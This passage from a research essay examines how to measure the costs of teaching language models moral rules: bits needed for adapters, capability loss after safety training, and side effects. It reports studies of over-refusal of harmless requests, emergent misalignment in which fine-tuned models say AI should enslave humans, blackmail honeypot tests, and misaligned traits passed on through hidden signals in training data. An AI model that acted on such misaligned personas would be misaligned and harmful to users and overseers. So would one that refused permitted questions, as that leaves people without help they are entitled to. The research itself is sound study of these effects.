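The closest real case to the large adapter is a rule about refusing harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) taught this rule to models with 7 to 14 billion weights in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. An adapter at the smallest setting was about as effective as retraining all the weights. They did not report the adapter's size in bits, but it would be in the tens of millions.

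The blackmail experiments provide another rough estimate. If a token averages four characters and each character carries one bit, Anthropic's 3 million tokens of advice contain about 12 million bits and its 85 million tokens of honeypot data about 340 million. Both datasets reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots by similar amounts, so the smaller figure is the better upper bound on the bits needed for that reduction.

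A prompt program is a flawed measure of internalization because the model still depends on seeing the rule. The developer could instead require a program that changes the weights and then answers without the prompt, but this program need not be much longer. It could contain the same 94 characters and some code that makes the model write sample situations, answer them with the rule in view, and train itself to give the same answers without it. The code might add a few thousand bits, along with a great deal of computation that the bit count omits.

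### Short programs that are hard to find

The count also leaves out the effort of finding a program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 problems, yet the length of a parameter program includes only the finished adapter and its script. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) exploits this omission. Training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning often gives poor results because useful rewards are rare, so its researchers train a teacher model with no size limit, then distil what it has learned into a student adapter of a few kilobytes. A rule could therefore need few bits and still have a large alignment burden in examples or computation.

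The search also affects how tight the bounds are. Morris and colleagues invented an adapter that can shrink to a single number. They trained one with 13 numbers, or 208 bits, by reinforcement learning, and it raised a post-trained Qwen model's score on the same kind of mathematics problems from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised training on worked answers, also with 13 numbers, raised the score only to 83 per cent. The 208 bits exclude the code that rebuilds the adapter, but even with several thousand bits of code the total is far below the tens of millions for an ordinary LoRA adapter. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) lowers the bit count in another way, by rounding an adapter's weights more coarsely and compressing the result before measuring its length, instead of allowing a fixed 16 bits for each weight.

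So a low upper bound may only mean that many people have looked for a short program. If the best known program for Rule A has 4,000 bits and the best for Rule B has 40,000, Rule B could still be simpler. To exclude that, researchers would need to show that Rule B requires more than 4,000 bits, but these experiments supply no lower bounds.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound for a different quantity. In their model, a designer sends an AI system a message about her preferences, and the system derives its objective from that message. The message needs at least as many bits as the objective contains about her true preferences. They argue that specifying a safe objective for an extremely capable system would take an impractically long message. This is compatible with adapting a model in a few kilobytes, because a high average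 score on a fixed range of inputs is a much weaker requirement than safety under extreme optimization.

### What the count is relative to

Program length depends on the programming language. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the complexity of any task by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant hardly matters for a program of a billion bits, but it can outweigh everything else for a moral rule of 94 characters. In the example above, the script is about 40 times as long as the rule. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count libraries toward program length, so a programmer could put the rule into a library and it would then add almost nothing. They note that people could abuse their convention in this way. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the general point that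 a description can be short in one code and very long in another.

The new language may shorten one rule's program and lengthen the other's, so the constant does not necessarily cancel when one compares two rules. The rules are certain to stay in the same order after a change of language only if their complexities differ by more than twice the constant.

The count also depends on what the model has already learned. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that models can acquire a behaviour with fewer weight changes if they already show it in some hidden context. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can bring out much of a model's best performance when the ability is already present. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly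 chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained weights as Llama models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

A familiar rule such as "do not steal" may therefore take far fewer bits than a rule that relies on an unfamiliar concept, regardless of how hard each is to follow. A rule's complexity will also differ between checkpoints, so a bit count means little unless we know the starting model.

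### Adding up two rules

Suppose a developer knows the complexity of two rules separately and wants the figure for both together. The simplest case is one where each situation falls under only one of the rules and a short test can tell which. One rule might concern patients' medical records, for example, and the other the crediting of sources in essays. The developer can then write a program that runs the test and hands the situation to the right one of the two programs. This gives an upper bound:

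C(*A* and *B* | θ) ≤ C(*A* | θ) + C(*B* | θ) + *r*

Here *r* is the combined length of the test and the code that joins the programs. If the rules take 4,000 and 5,000 bits separately, together they take at least 5,000 bits and at most 9,000 + *r*. The lower bound holds because any program that meets both targets also meets the one that needs 5,000 bits.

The true figure may be well below the sum because the rules share material. Two 3,800-bit prompt programs contain the same 3,704-bit script, so a combined program needs it only once and may come to about 3,900 bits. Rules can also share moral content. If a program already includes a rule against deceiving customers, extending it to colleagues takes only a few more words.

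The bound assumes that the two programs are kept separate. If the developer trains both rules into the same weights, the second round of training may disturb what the first one taught. Canale gives a related warning that, although safety behaviour may be concentrated in a few weights, capability regression (the loss of general ability) is spread over the network, and the losses from correcting individual failures do not simply add up.

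Even the upper bound fails when rules conflict. Suppose one rule requires the model to answer every question truthfully and another forbids it to repeat what a user has told it in confidence. A manager asks whether an employee is looking for another job, and the employee has told the model in confidence that he is. Both rules apply, so no test can assign the situation to one of them. The developer has to specify which rule prevails, because neither program contains that information. "Confidentiality comes first" would take about 30 bits. A policy that weighed the seriousness of the matter, the employee's consent and earlier promises could take more bits than the two rules combined.

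The joint target may also be impossible to meet. Suppose both rules are scored on the same set of situations, they conflict in 10 per cent of them, and each has a target of 99 per cent compliance. Every conflict forces a violation of at least one rule, so the two violation rates add up to at least 10 per cent, but the targets allow a total of only 2 per cent. No program of any length can meet both targets, so the joint complexity is undefined until the developer changes the scoring, for example by not counting violations of the lower-ranked rule when the two conflict.

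## How much capability does the model lose?

A bit count measures how much someone has to add to a model, but not how the addition affects the rest of it. Training on a rule changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, such as arithmetic and translation, so it may get worse at them. A rule consequentialist would count this capability regression as an internalization cost. Like the apathy in Hooker's example, it is a lasting effect of the teaching that a test of whether the learner follows the rule would not detect.

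### Before and after

Researchers measure general ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring procedure. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and IFEval checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about the form of its answer. To find the regression, researchers run the same benchmarks on the starting model and the trained model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as the difference:

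capability regression = score before training − score after training

This figure means little without the violation rate the training achieved. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers), to refuse harmful requests. They trained one copy on 1,000 examples from the DirectRefusal dataset, in which a short stock passage of thinking leads straight to a refusal, and another on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which contain long passages of reasoning.

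| Model | Average score on three reasoning benchmarks | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The model lost 7 points when trained on SafeChain and 31 when trained on DirectRefusal. These figures don't show which dataset teaches the rule with less loss of capability, because the model trained on SafeChain still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Reducing that to DirectRefusal's 0.8 per cent might have lowered its score by another 5 points or another 50. Dividing the points lost by the reduction in harmful answers doesn't solve the problem, because the last violations may be harder to remove than the first, as they were in the blackmail experiments.

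A fair comparison requires training several copies of the model with each recipe, using different amounts of data or settings, and plotting capability against the violation rate. The regression for each recipe is the drop in capability at the point where its curve reaches the target violation rate. Canale defines the capability cost of alignment this way, as the capability lost once the model reaches a fixed target.

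Sometimes training reduces a model's capability without teaching it the rule. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent. Its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. Because the model didn't learn the rule, the 8-point drop doesn't measure the capability lost by learning it.

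Small benchmarks add noise. AIME24, one of the three in the table, has only 30 problems but makes up a third of the average. SafeChain reduced the score on it from 40 to 30 per cent, a difference of three problems that accounts for nearly half of the 7-point drop in the average.

### From InstructGPT to reasoning models

The idea of an alignment tax goes back to Askell and colleagues in 2021. OpenAI encountered one in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained by reinforcement learning on human ratings. This training lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks, but OpenAI greatly reduced the losses by mixing in updates on pretraining data. The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion, a result Canale calls an "alignment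 bonus". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and reduced them by merging models.

Recent results for reasoning models vary widely, even with the same training data. The creators of SafeChain reported that training on their dataset could improve scores on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered scores on all three benchmarks they used, and concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that SafeChain reduced accuracy by about 20 per cent, even when extra reasoning examples were added to the training data.

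Other recipes have done much better. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes one that reduced unsafe answers from 53.4 to 1.0 per cent while maintaining general reasoning. The recipe's last component reduced unsafe answers only from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent, but it raised scores on all four reasoning benchmarks. So a large loss of capability under one recipe is not evidence that the rule itself causes the loss.

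### Teaching the rule during pretraining

Developers can also start during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, on questions related to the documents, the model trained without them chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9 per cent of the time. On questions from other sources, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent.

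All the models were then given the same post-training and tested on seven benchmarks. A model trained on the documents throughout pretraining has no earlier version without them, so Tice and colleagues compared it with a matched model that was never trained on them. The table also includes a model trained on the documents only in a short extra stage after the rest of pretraining.

| Benchmark | Without the documents | Documents throughout | Documents at the end |
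|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66% | 55% | 63% |
| IFEval (obeying instructions) | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (facts) | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 45% | 47% |

The two models trained on the documents had similar violation rates after post-training, 13.2 per cent with documents throughout and 15.2 per cent with documents at the end, so their capability losses are easy to compare. The model trained on documents at the end lost about half as much capability on average and used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. But it lost three times as much on MMLU, so a developer who cared mainly about factual knowledge would prefer the model trained on documents throughout.

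Tice and colleagues call the loss of capability minimal. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish its size. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat, so nobody knows how much the scores would differ between two runs with identical data. The creators of the main pretraining dataset had also tuned it for MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost any other text might lower those scores.

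### Why some recipes cause more forgetting

A model that trains on something new often gets worse at what it could do before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with many settings. To compare the methods at equal success on the new task, they plotted the best performance on old benchmarks that each method achieved at each level of new-task performance. The old scores hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell substantially under supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered them sharply even when it improved the new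 task only slightly.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this with the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over answers *y* that the starting model might give on the new task, of

log (probability of *y* before training ÷ probability of *y* after training)

The measure of change is zero if the model's output probabilities stay the same after training, and it grows as they move away from their original values. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers that it already gives some of the time, so it tends to end up close to its original behavior. In supervised learning, the answers can come from any source. For example, a model can decline a request for blackmail in its usual style or in a stock phrase that it would almost never have used. Both comply with the rule, but learning the stock phrase changes the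 probabilities more.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could answer with any odd digit for an odd image and any even digit for an even one, so many sets of answers were equally correct. Supervised training on the correct set closest to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) argues that the KL divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. It also finds that reinforcement learning disrupts a model's internal circuits less but learns the new task more slowly.

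These tasks are skills rather than moral rules. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a moral rule in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They trained models not to adopt a wrong answer just because the user suggests it. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, receives the question without the suggestion, and the student receives it with the suggestion. In the supervised version, the student is trained to reproduce answers the teacher generated in advance. In the on-policy version, the student generates its own answers, and training moves the probability of each token towards the teacher's.

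The models originally adopted the wrong answer 15.4 per cent of the time. Supervised training reduced this to 11.2 per cent and on-policy training to 8.1 per cent. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, lost between 15 and 35 points on each of three general benchmarks under supervised training but no more than about 7 under on-policy training. On-policy training taught the rule better and did less damage, so here it ranks higher even without matching the violation rates. It uses more computation because the student has to write new answers at every step and the teacher has to score them.

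*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites evidence that smaller weight updates during supervised training help preserve general ability. Developers also still use a version of OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT. For example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of the starting model's original post-training data, and answers generated by that model, into the new training set.

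### Converting points into compute

A one-point drop can mean a different loss of capability on different benchmarks. PIQA offers two choices, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The fall from 66 to 55 in the pretraining experiment therefore removed about two-thirds of the model's lead over guessing. One way to compare drops across benchmarks is to estimate how much less training compute would have produced each one.

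Suppose that, within a family of models, ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. Losing 1 point is then like multiplying the compute by 10^(−1/10), or 0.79. The model performs as if its developer had used 79 per cent of the compute, so the drop is worth about a fifth of it. In general, if ten times the compute adds *s* points, then

share of compute lost = 1 − 10^(−*d*/*s*)

where *d* is the drop in points. With *s* = 10, a drop of 2 points is worth 37 per cent and a drop of 4 points 60 per cent. On a benchmark where ten times the compute adds 20 points, a 1-point drop is worth only 11 per cent.

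A limit on regression that seems strict can still permit a large loss. When Canale trained Qwen models to avoid false answers and risky choices, a run met its target only if MMLU accuracy stayed within 2 points of its starting value. If MMLU rose 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that limit would allow a loss equivalent to 37 per cent of pretraining compute. This could be far more compute than the training itself uses. In Canale's analysis of small text classifiers, training them to resist attacks took at most about 0.3 per cent of pretraining compute.

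Researchers have made such conversions with real models, usually starting from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), increases of only 2 to 4 per cent in the loss corresponded to losing roughly 19 to 33 per cent of the compute, because extra compute lowers the loss so slowly. These figures are rough because they come from a curve with three unknowns fitted to only six training runs. Conversions also become unreliable near the top of a benchmark, where even a lot of extra compute barely raises the score.

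### Gains, losses and the choice of benchmarks

Training on a rule can raise scores. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as zero in such cases, but this makes harmless training look harmful. Suppose a rule has no real effect on ability, and one run scores 1 point higher while another scores 1 point lower. The average change is zero, but if the gain counts as zero, the average tax is half a point. Canale therefore recommends recording gains as negative costs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) keeps the sign and reports the average change over three benchmarks.

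If a model's general ability improves after it is trained on a rule, the cause may be the quality of the training text rather than the rule. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that safety material in pretraining left general ability about the same or slightly better, and attributed this to the high quality of the synthetic text. A developer could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of text quality by training another copy of the model on equally good text that doesn't teach the rule.

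The choice of benchmark can also determine whether a method appears to improve or harm a model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a small model from learning biology. This differs from teaching a model a rule but raises the same measurement problem. One method replaced all training articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment with articles on other subjects. On culture, geography and history, the model gained the equivalent of 15 per cent of the training compute, because it had trained on more articles about them. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it lost the equivalent of 67 per cent.

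Averages can hide losses. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of three models with 7 billion weights each, warns that a model can do well on aggregate scores while failing most of the specific tests behind them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their three benchmarks leave out programming, long documents and conversation quality. Anyone reporting a figure for capability regression must therefore list the benchmarks and the change on each.

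### Lost or withheld?

A model that solves fewer mathematics problems after training may have become worse at mathematics, or it may have kept its ability but not used it. The simplest way to tell is to read the failures. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems before training. Afterwards it solves 700, gets 180 wrong and refuses 120. Its score has fallen by 10 percentage points, but it still solves 79.5 per cent of the problems it attempts. Unless it refuses mainly the hard problems, its ability is probably intact and the drop is due to over-refusal.

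Another check is to test tasks that the rule doesn't touch. After training on a rule against helping to make weapons, a model might do worse in chemistry and just as well in algebra. It may then be withholding chemistry that resembles what the rule forbids. If its algebra also gets worse, and it is giving wrong answers rather than refusing, the training has done something more general. (Refusals that the rule requires are not a regression at all.)

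Han and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On a fixed set of 100 jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b had a violation rate of 0 per cent after supervised training and 1 per cent after on-policy training. But the supervised version's scores fell below 10 per cent on all three general benchmarks, while the on-policy version kept much of its ability. The supervised version also refused far more harmless requests, so some of the drop in its scores may have come from refusals rather than lost ability.

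A model can also perform below its ability without refusing. The DirectRefusal examples all contain the same short passage of thinking, and a model that learned to think briefly about everything would do badly in mathematics even if it knew as much as before. Making the model reason at greater length would test this. But brevity may not be the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

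In other cases, the ability itself seems to have suffered. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and it found the right word after long reasoning. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer but couldn't find the word. This is only one example, but refusal can't explain it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that some post-training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. According to the survey, studies of certain models fit this hypothesis, but they don't show that reasoning is always unaffected.

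The most direct way to test whether a model has lost an ability is to try to restore it. If a different prompt or a little extra training works, the model had probably kept most of the ability. Shilov and colleagues retrained models on biology and counted the tokens they needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard "unlearning" procedure needed 13 million tokens, while models originally trained without biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. This suggests that the procedure had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it. Failure to restore an ability is weaker evidence that it is gone. *The Viscosity of Logic* reports losses that did not recover when the researchers relaxed the training that had caused them, but another method might have worked.

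A developer who restores an ability this way should then test again whether the model follows the rule. If the extra training has brought back the violations, the model no longer meets the target, and the original drop still counts as capability lost in reaching it.

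## What else changes in the model's behaviour?

Training a model on a rule can change how it behaves in situations that the rule doesn't cover, even if the model keeps all its abilities. For example, a model trained not to explain how to make explosives might stop explaining how a car's airbag inflates. Such changes are called *behavioural side effects*, and they count as internalization costs, or as benefits if they are welcome.

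Whether a change is a side effect depends on the rule's scope. If the developer had wanted the model to avoid the whole subject of explosions, not discussing airbags would be compliance, and any resulting harm would be a compliance effect. The developer therefore has to state the rule's scope before measuring what happens outside it.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most familiar side effect of training on prohibitions. To detect it, researchers ask harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones and compare refusal rates before and after training. XSTest, a test set used in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A safe prompt might be "How do I kill a process on my computer?"

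The unsafe prompts matter because a low refusal rate isn't always good. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and 15 separate prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the time. Without those 15, a model that never refused anything would look best.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that over-refusal happens because harmless wording in harmful requests can become a trigger for refusal. For example, if we delete "to steal her jewellery" from "How do I get into my neighbour's house to steal her jewellery?", the remaining question is one that someone feeding the neighbour's cat might ask. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests they accepted.

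The amount of over-refusal also depends on how the model is trained. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to decline both dangerous requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Models that learned to decline dangerous requests before the other questions lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Models trained in the reverse order learned both kinds of refusal and kept their abilities.

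### Opinions in the Middle East and North Africa

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) studied refusals on questions whose right answers are known. They put 864 questions to 26 models. The questions came from two opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, with 1.53 million human responses. Some prompts asked the model to answer as a person from a given country, and others asked how an average person there would answer. The researchers classed 47 questions as benign, such as how important family is, 788 as moderate, and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and acceptance of gay people.

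Fully post-trained models refused 23.9 per cent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 per cent of the benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues call this 11.5-point difference a "safety tax", though other researchers use that term for lost capability. Most of these refusals are probably over-refusals, since reporting, for example, what people in Jordan think about divorce would not help anyone commit a crime.

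A difference between two kinds of question doesn't show that training caused it. OLMo-3 32B provides better evidence because this open model has a published checkpoint for each stage of training. The pretrained model refused 20.5 per cent of the sensitive questions. The rate fell to 9.3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 18.6 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers and to 35.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Post-training as a whole therefore added about 15 percentage points.

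Larger models did not reliably refuse more. Across 17 post-trained models of known size, the rank correlation between size and the safety tax was 0.169 (*p* = 0.517). Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe matters rather than size. But with only 17 models, they could easily have missed a moderate link, and within the OLMo family the tax was higher for the 32-billion-weight model (25.3 points) than for the 7-billion-weight model (9.8 points).

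The researchers also tested whether the models had learned the answers they withheld. When a model began to refuse, they recorded the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers, such as the numbers 1 to 4, and calculated the average answer these implied. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human average, the withheld answers to sensitive questions scored 0.718 and the answers given freely scored 0.690. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of 23 models. Zahraei and colleagues infer that training had blocked the knowledge without erasing it, an effect they call the *alignment veto*.

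The gap is small, and it vanished on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, although a comparison of the full spread of answers still favoured the withheld ones. An intervention on the model Tulu-3-8B gives stronger evidence. The researchers found questions that the model answered for one country and refused for another. When they copied its internal activity from the answered version into the refused one, it answered in 42 of 48 cases. Copying in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7 of 48. However, all 48 cases came from just 8 questions.

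Refusals are also hard to count. When people checked 500 responses that a small model had labelled as refusals, 27.2 per cent contained an answer, often a number after a long disclaimer. Correcting for this reduced the average tax from 7.3 to 6.2 points across all 26 models, including some early checkpoints that seldom refuse. For one model the tax fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points, so the figures for individual models are much less reliable than the average.

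Models refused sensitive questions about Palestine most often, 35.2 per cent of the time, even though their answers about Palestine were the most accurate. A rule consequentialist who gives priority to the worst off should care whose questions go unanswered.

### From a narrow rule to a wider character

Training on a rule might also change a model's general character. In *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues give the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person. They worry that this would teach Claude that it is "the kind of entity that cares more about covering" itself than about the person's needs. It might then become evasive about legal or medical questions too. This is one reason they prefer good judgement and explained rules to unexplained ones.

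Askell and colleagues describe this as their "present understanding" and give no measurements, so it is a developer's reasoning rather than an experimental result. Other researchers have measured something similar, but with harmful training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50 per cent of the time. This spread from a narrow task to general behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

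Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent that the answers imply. Only a malicious assistant would slip flaws into code unasked, but a helpful one might provide them to a teacher who asked. This fits Anthropic's reasoning that a model generalizes from what it does to the kind of assistant that would do it. But these models learned to harm users, so the result doesn't establish that a well-meant rule about professional help would make a model self-protective.

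According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model then expressed other attitudes they tested for, such as approval of AI systems that improve themselves, 31.5 per cent of the time on average. Putting ten of the exchanges in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-4.1 produced a similar average, 27.4 per cent, so the fine-tuning may have done little more than a few examples would.

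Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and more severely in larger ones. Models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early mostly avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping because misalignment and skill at the task kept growing together in the model they tracked. If early stopping does work for moral rules, a developer who continues training after reaching the target may be adding side effects with no benefit.

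Researchers also disagree about the cause. One view is that the model adopts a malicious persona it learned to imitate in pretraining. In support of this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking certain pre-existing patterns of internal activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a wholesale change of persona. They found that misalignment weakened as prompts got further from the training data in the original model's representations (an average correlation of −0.73). Models that were simply told to act evil showed no such pattern. Training data in the form of code also produced about half as much misalignment as the same content in the form of advice.

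The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues reported it for the network layer that gave the best result. Under either account, the evaluation should include situations at various distances from the training data, since a test using only distant ones could miss most of the effect.

If the meaning of the training data matters, explaining a rule might change its side effects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b five rules, including rules to be honest and avoid harm. One version of the rules gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a rule to favour America. The reasons made little difference overall. In simulations of an AI agent at work, the models trained on the first two versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original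 model, and the model trained on the third did so about as often. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's preference for explained rules, because favouring America is an odd reason to be honest.

### Looking for unexpected changes

A test for over-refusal can't detect a tendency to flatter users, so developers also need broad audits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items. For each kind, it compares the rate before and after training:

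shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 1 means the model now always misbehaves, 0 means no change, and a negative number means an improvement. The researchers applied this test to eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets. Training on insecure code produced essentially no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, but it increased discrimination, with an average shift of 0.18. Pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

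For most datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed. A developer teaching a moral rule could train a similar control on the same prompts with ordinary answers.

The control answers should come from the same source as the other answers, because a side effect may come from the model that wrote the training data rather than from the rule. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

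Comparing a model's internal activity before and after training can suggest where else its behaviour may have changed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted this activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. If training on a rule about explosives produced a similar shift on questions about cooking, a developer would have reason to test the model's cooking advice. The shift alone wouldn't show whether the advice had become better or worse.

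### Good side effects

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reverse of emergent misalignment. They started with a 7-billion-weight Mistral model that gave harmful answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 500 good responses to requests about one kind of wrongdoing, either harassment or illegal acts, plus 500 ordinary helpful answers. The models also improved on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Even in the weakest case, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points.

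A model that had only become more likely to refuse would also do better on this test, so the benefit is clear only if over-refusal stays low. If it does, a rule against harassment also reduces other kinds of harm. A report on side effects should therefore list both improvements and regressions. One narrow fine-tune can change several behaviours. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

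### Weighing the effects

Adding up the list requires weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives each behaviour equal weight in its overall score, which is reasonable for ranking models. As a measure of cost it would be strange, because it would treat more flattery and more help with chemical weapons as equally bad. For a rule consequentialist, the weight of an effect should depend on how often it occurs and how much harm it does:

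total harm = sum over all effects of (relevant conversations × change in rate × harm per occurrence)

The change here has to be measured as the difference between the two rates. A rise from 50 to 75 per cent and a rise from 10 to 55 per cent are both shifts of 0.5 on the scale above, but the second adds almost twice as many bad answers.

Suppose that training on the rule about explosives makes a model more cautious in general, with three side effects. It refuses an extra 4 per cent of harmless chemistry questions, and each refusal does 1 unit of harm. It sends an extra 10 per cent of people with everyday worries to a professional instead of helping them, which does 2 units of harm each time. It also gives dangerous answers to 0.2 per cent fewer medical questions, which avoids 100 units of harm each time. The table shows the harm per 10,000 conversations in three products that use the model.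 All the figures are invented.

| Effect | Study app | Health service | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused chemistry questions | 3,000 × 0.04 × 1 = 120 | 50 × 0.04 × 1 = 2 | 200 × 0.04 × 1 = 8 |
| Needless referrals | 100 × 0.10 × 2 = 20 | 2,000 × 0.10 × 2 = 400 | 500 × 0.10 × 2 = 100 |
| Dangerous medical answers | 50 × −0.002 × 100 = −10 | 4,000 × −0.002 × 100 = −800 | 500 × −0.002 × 100 = −100 |
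| Total | 130 | −398 | 8 |

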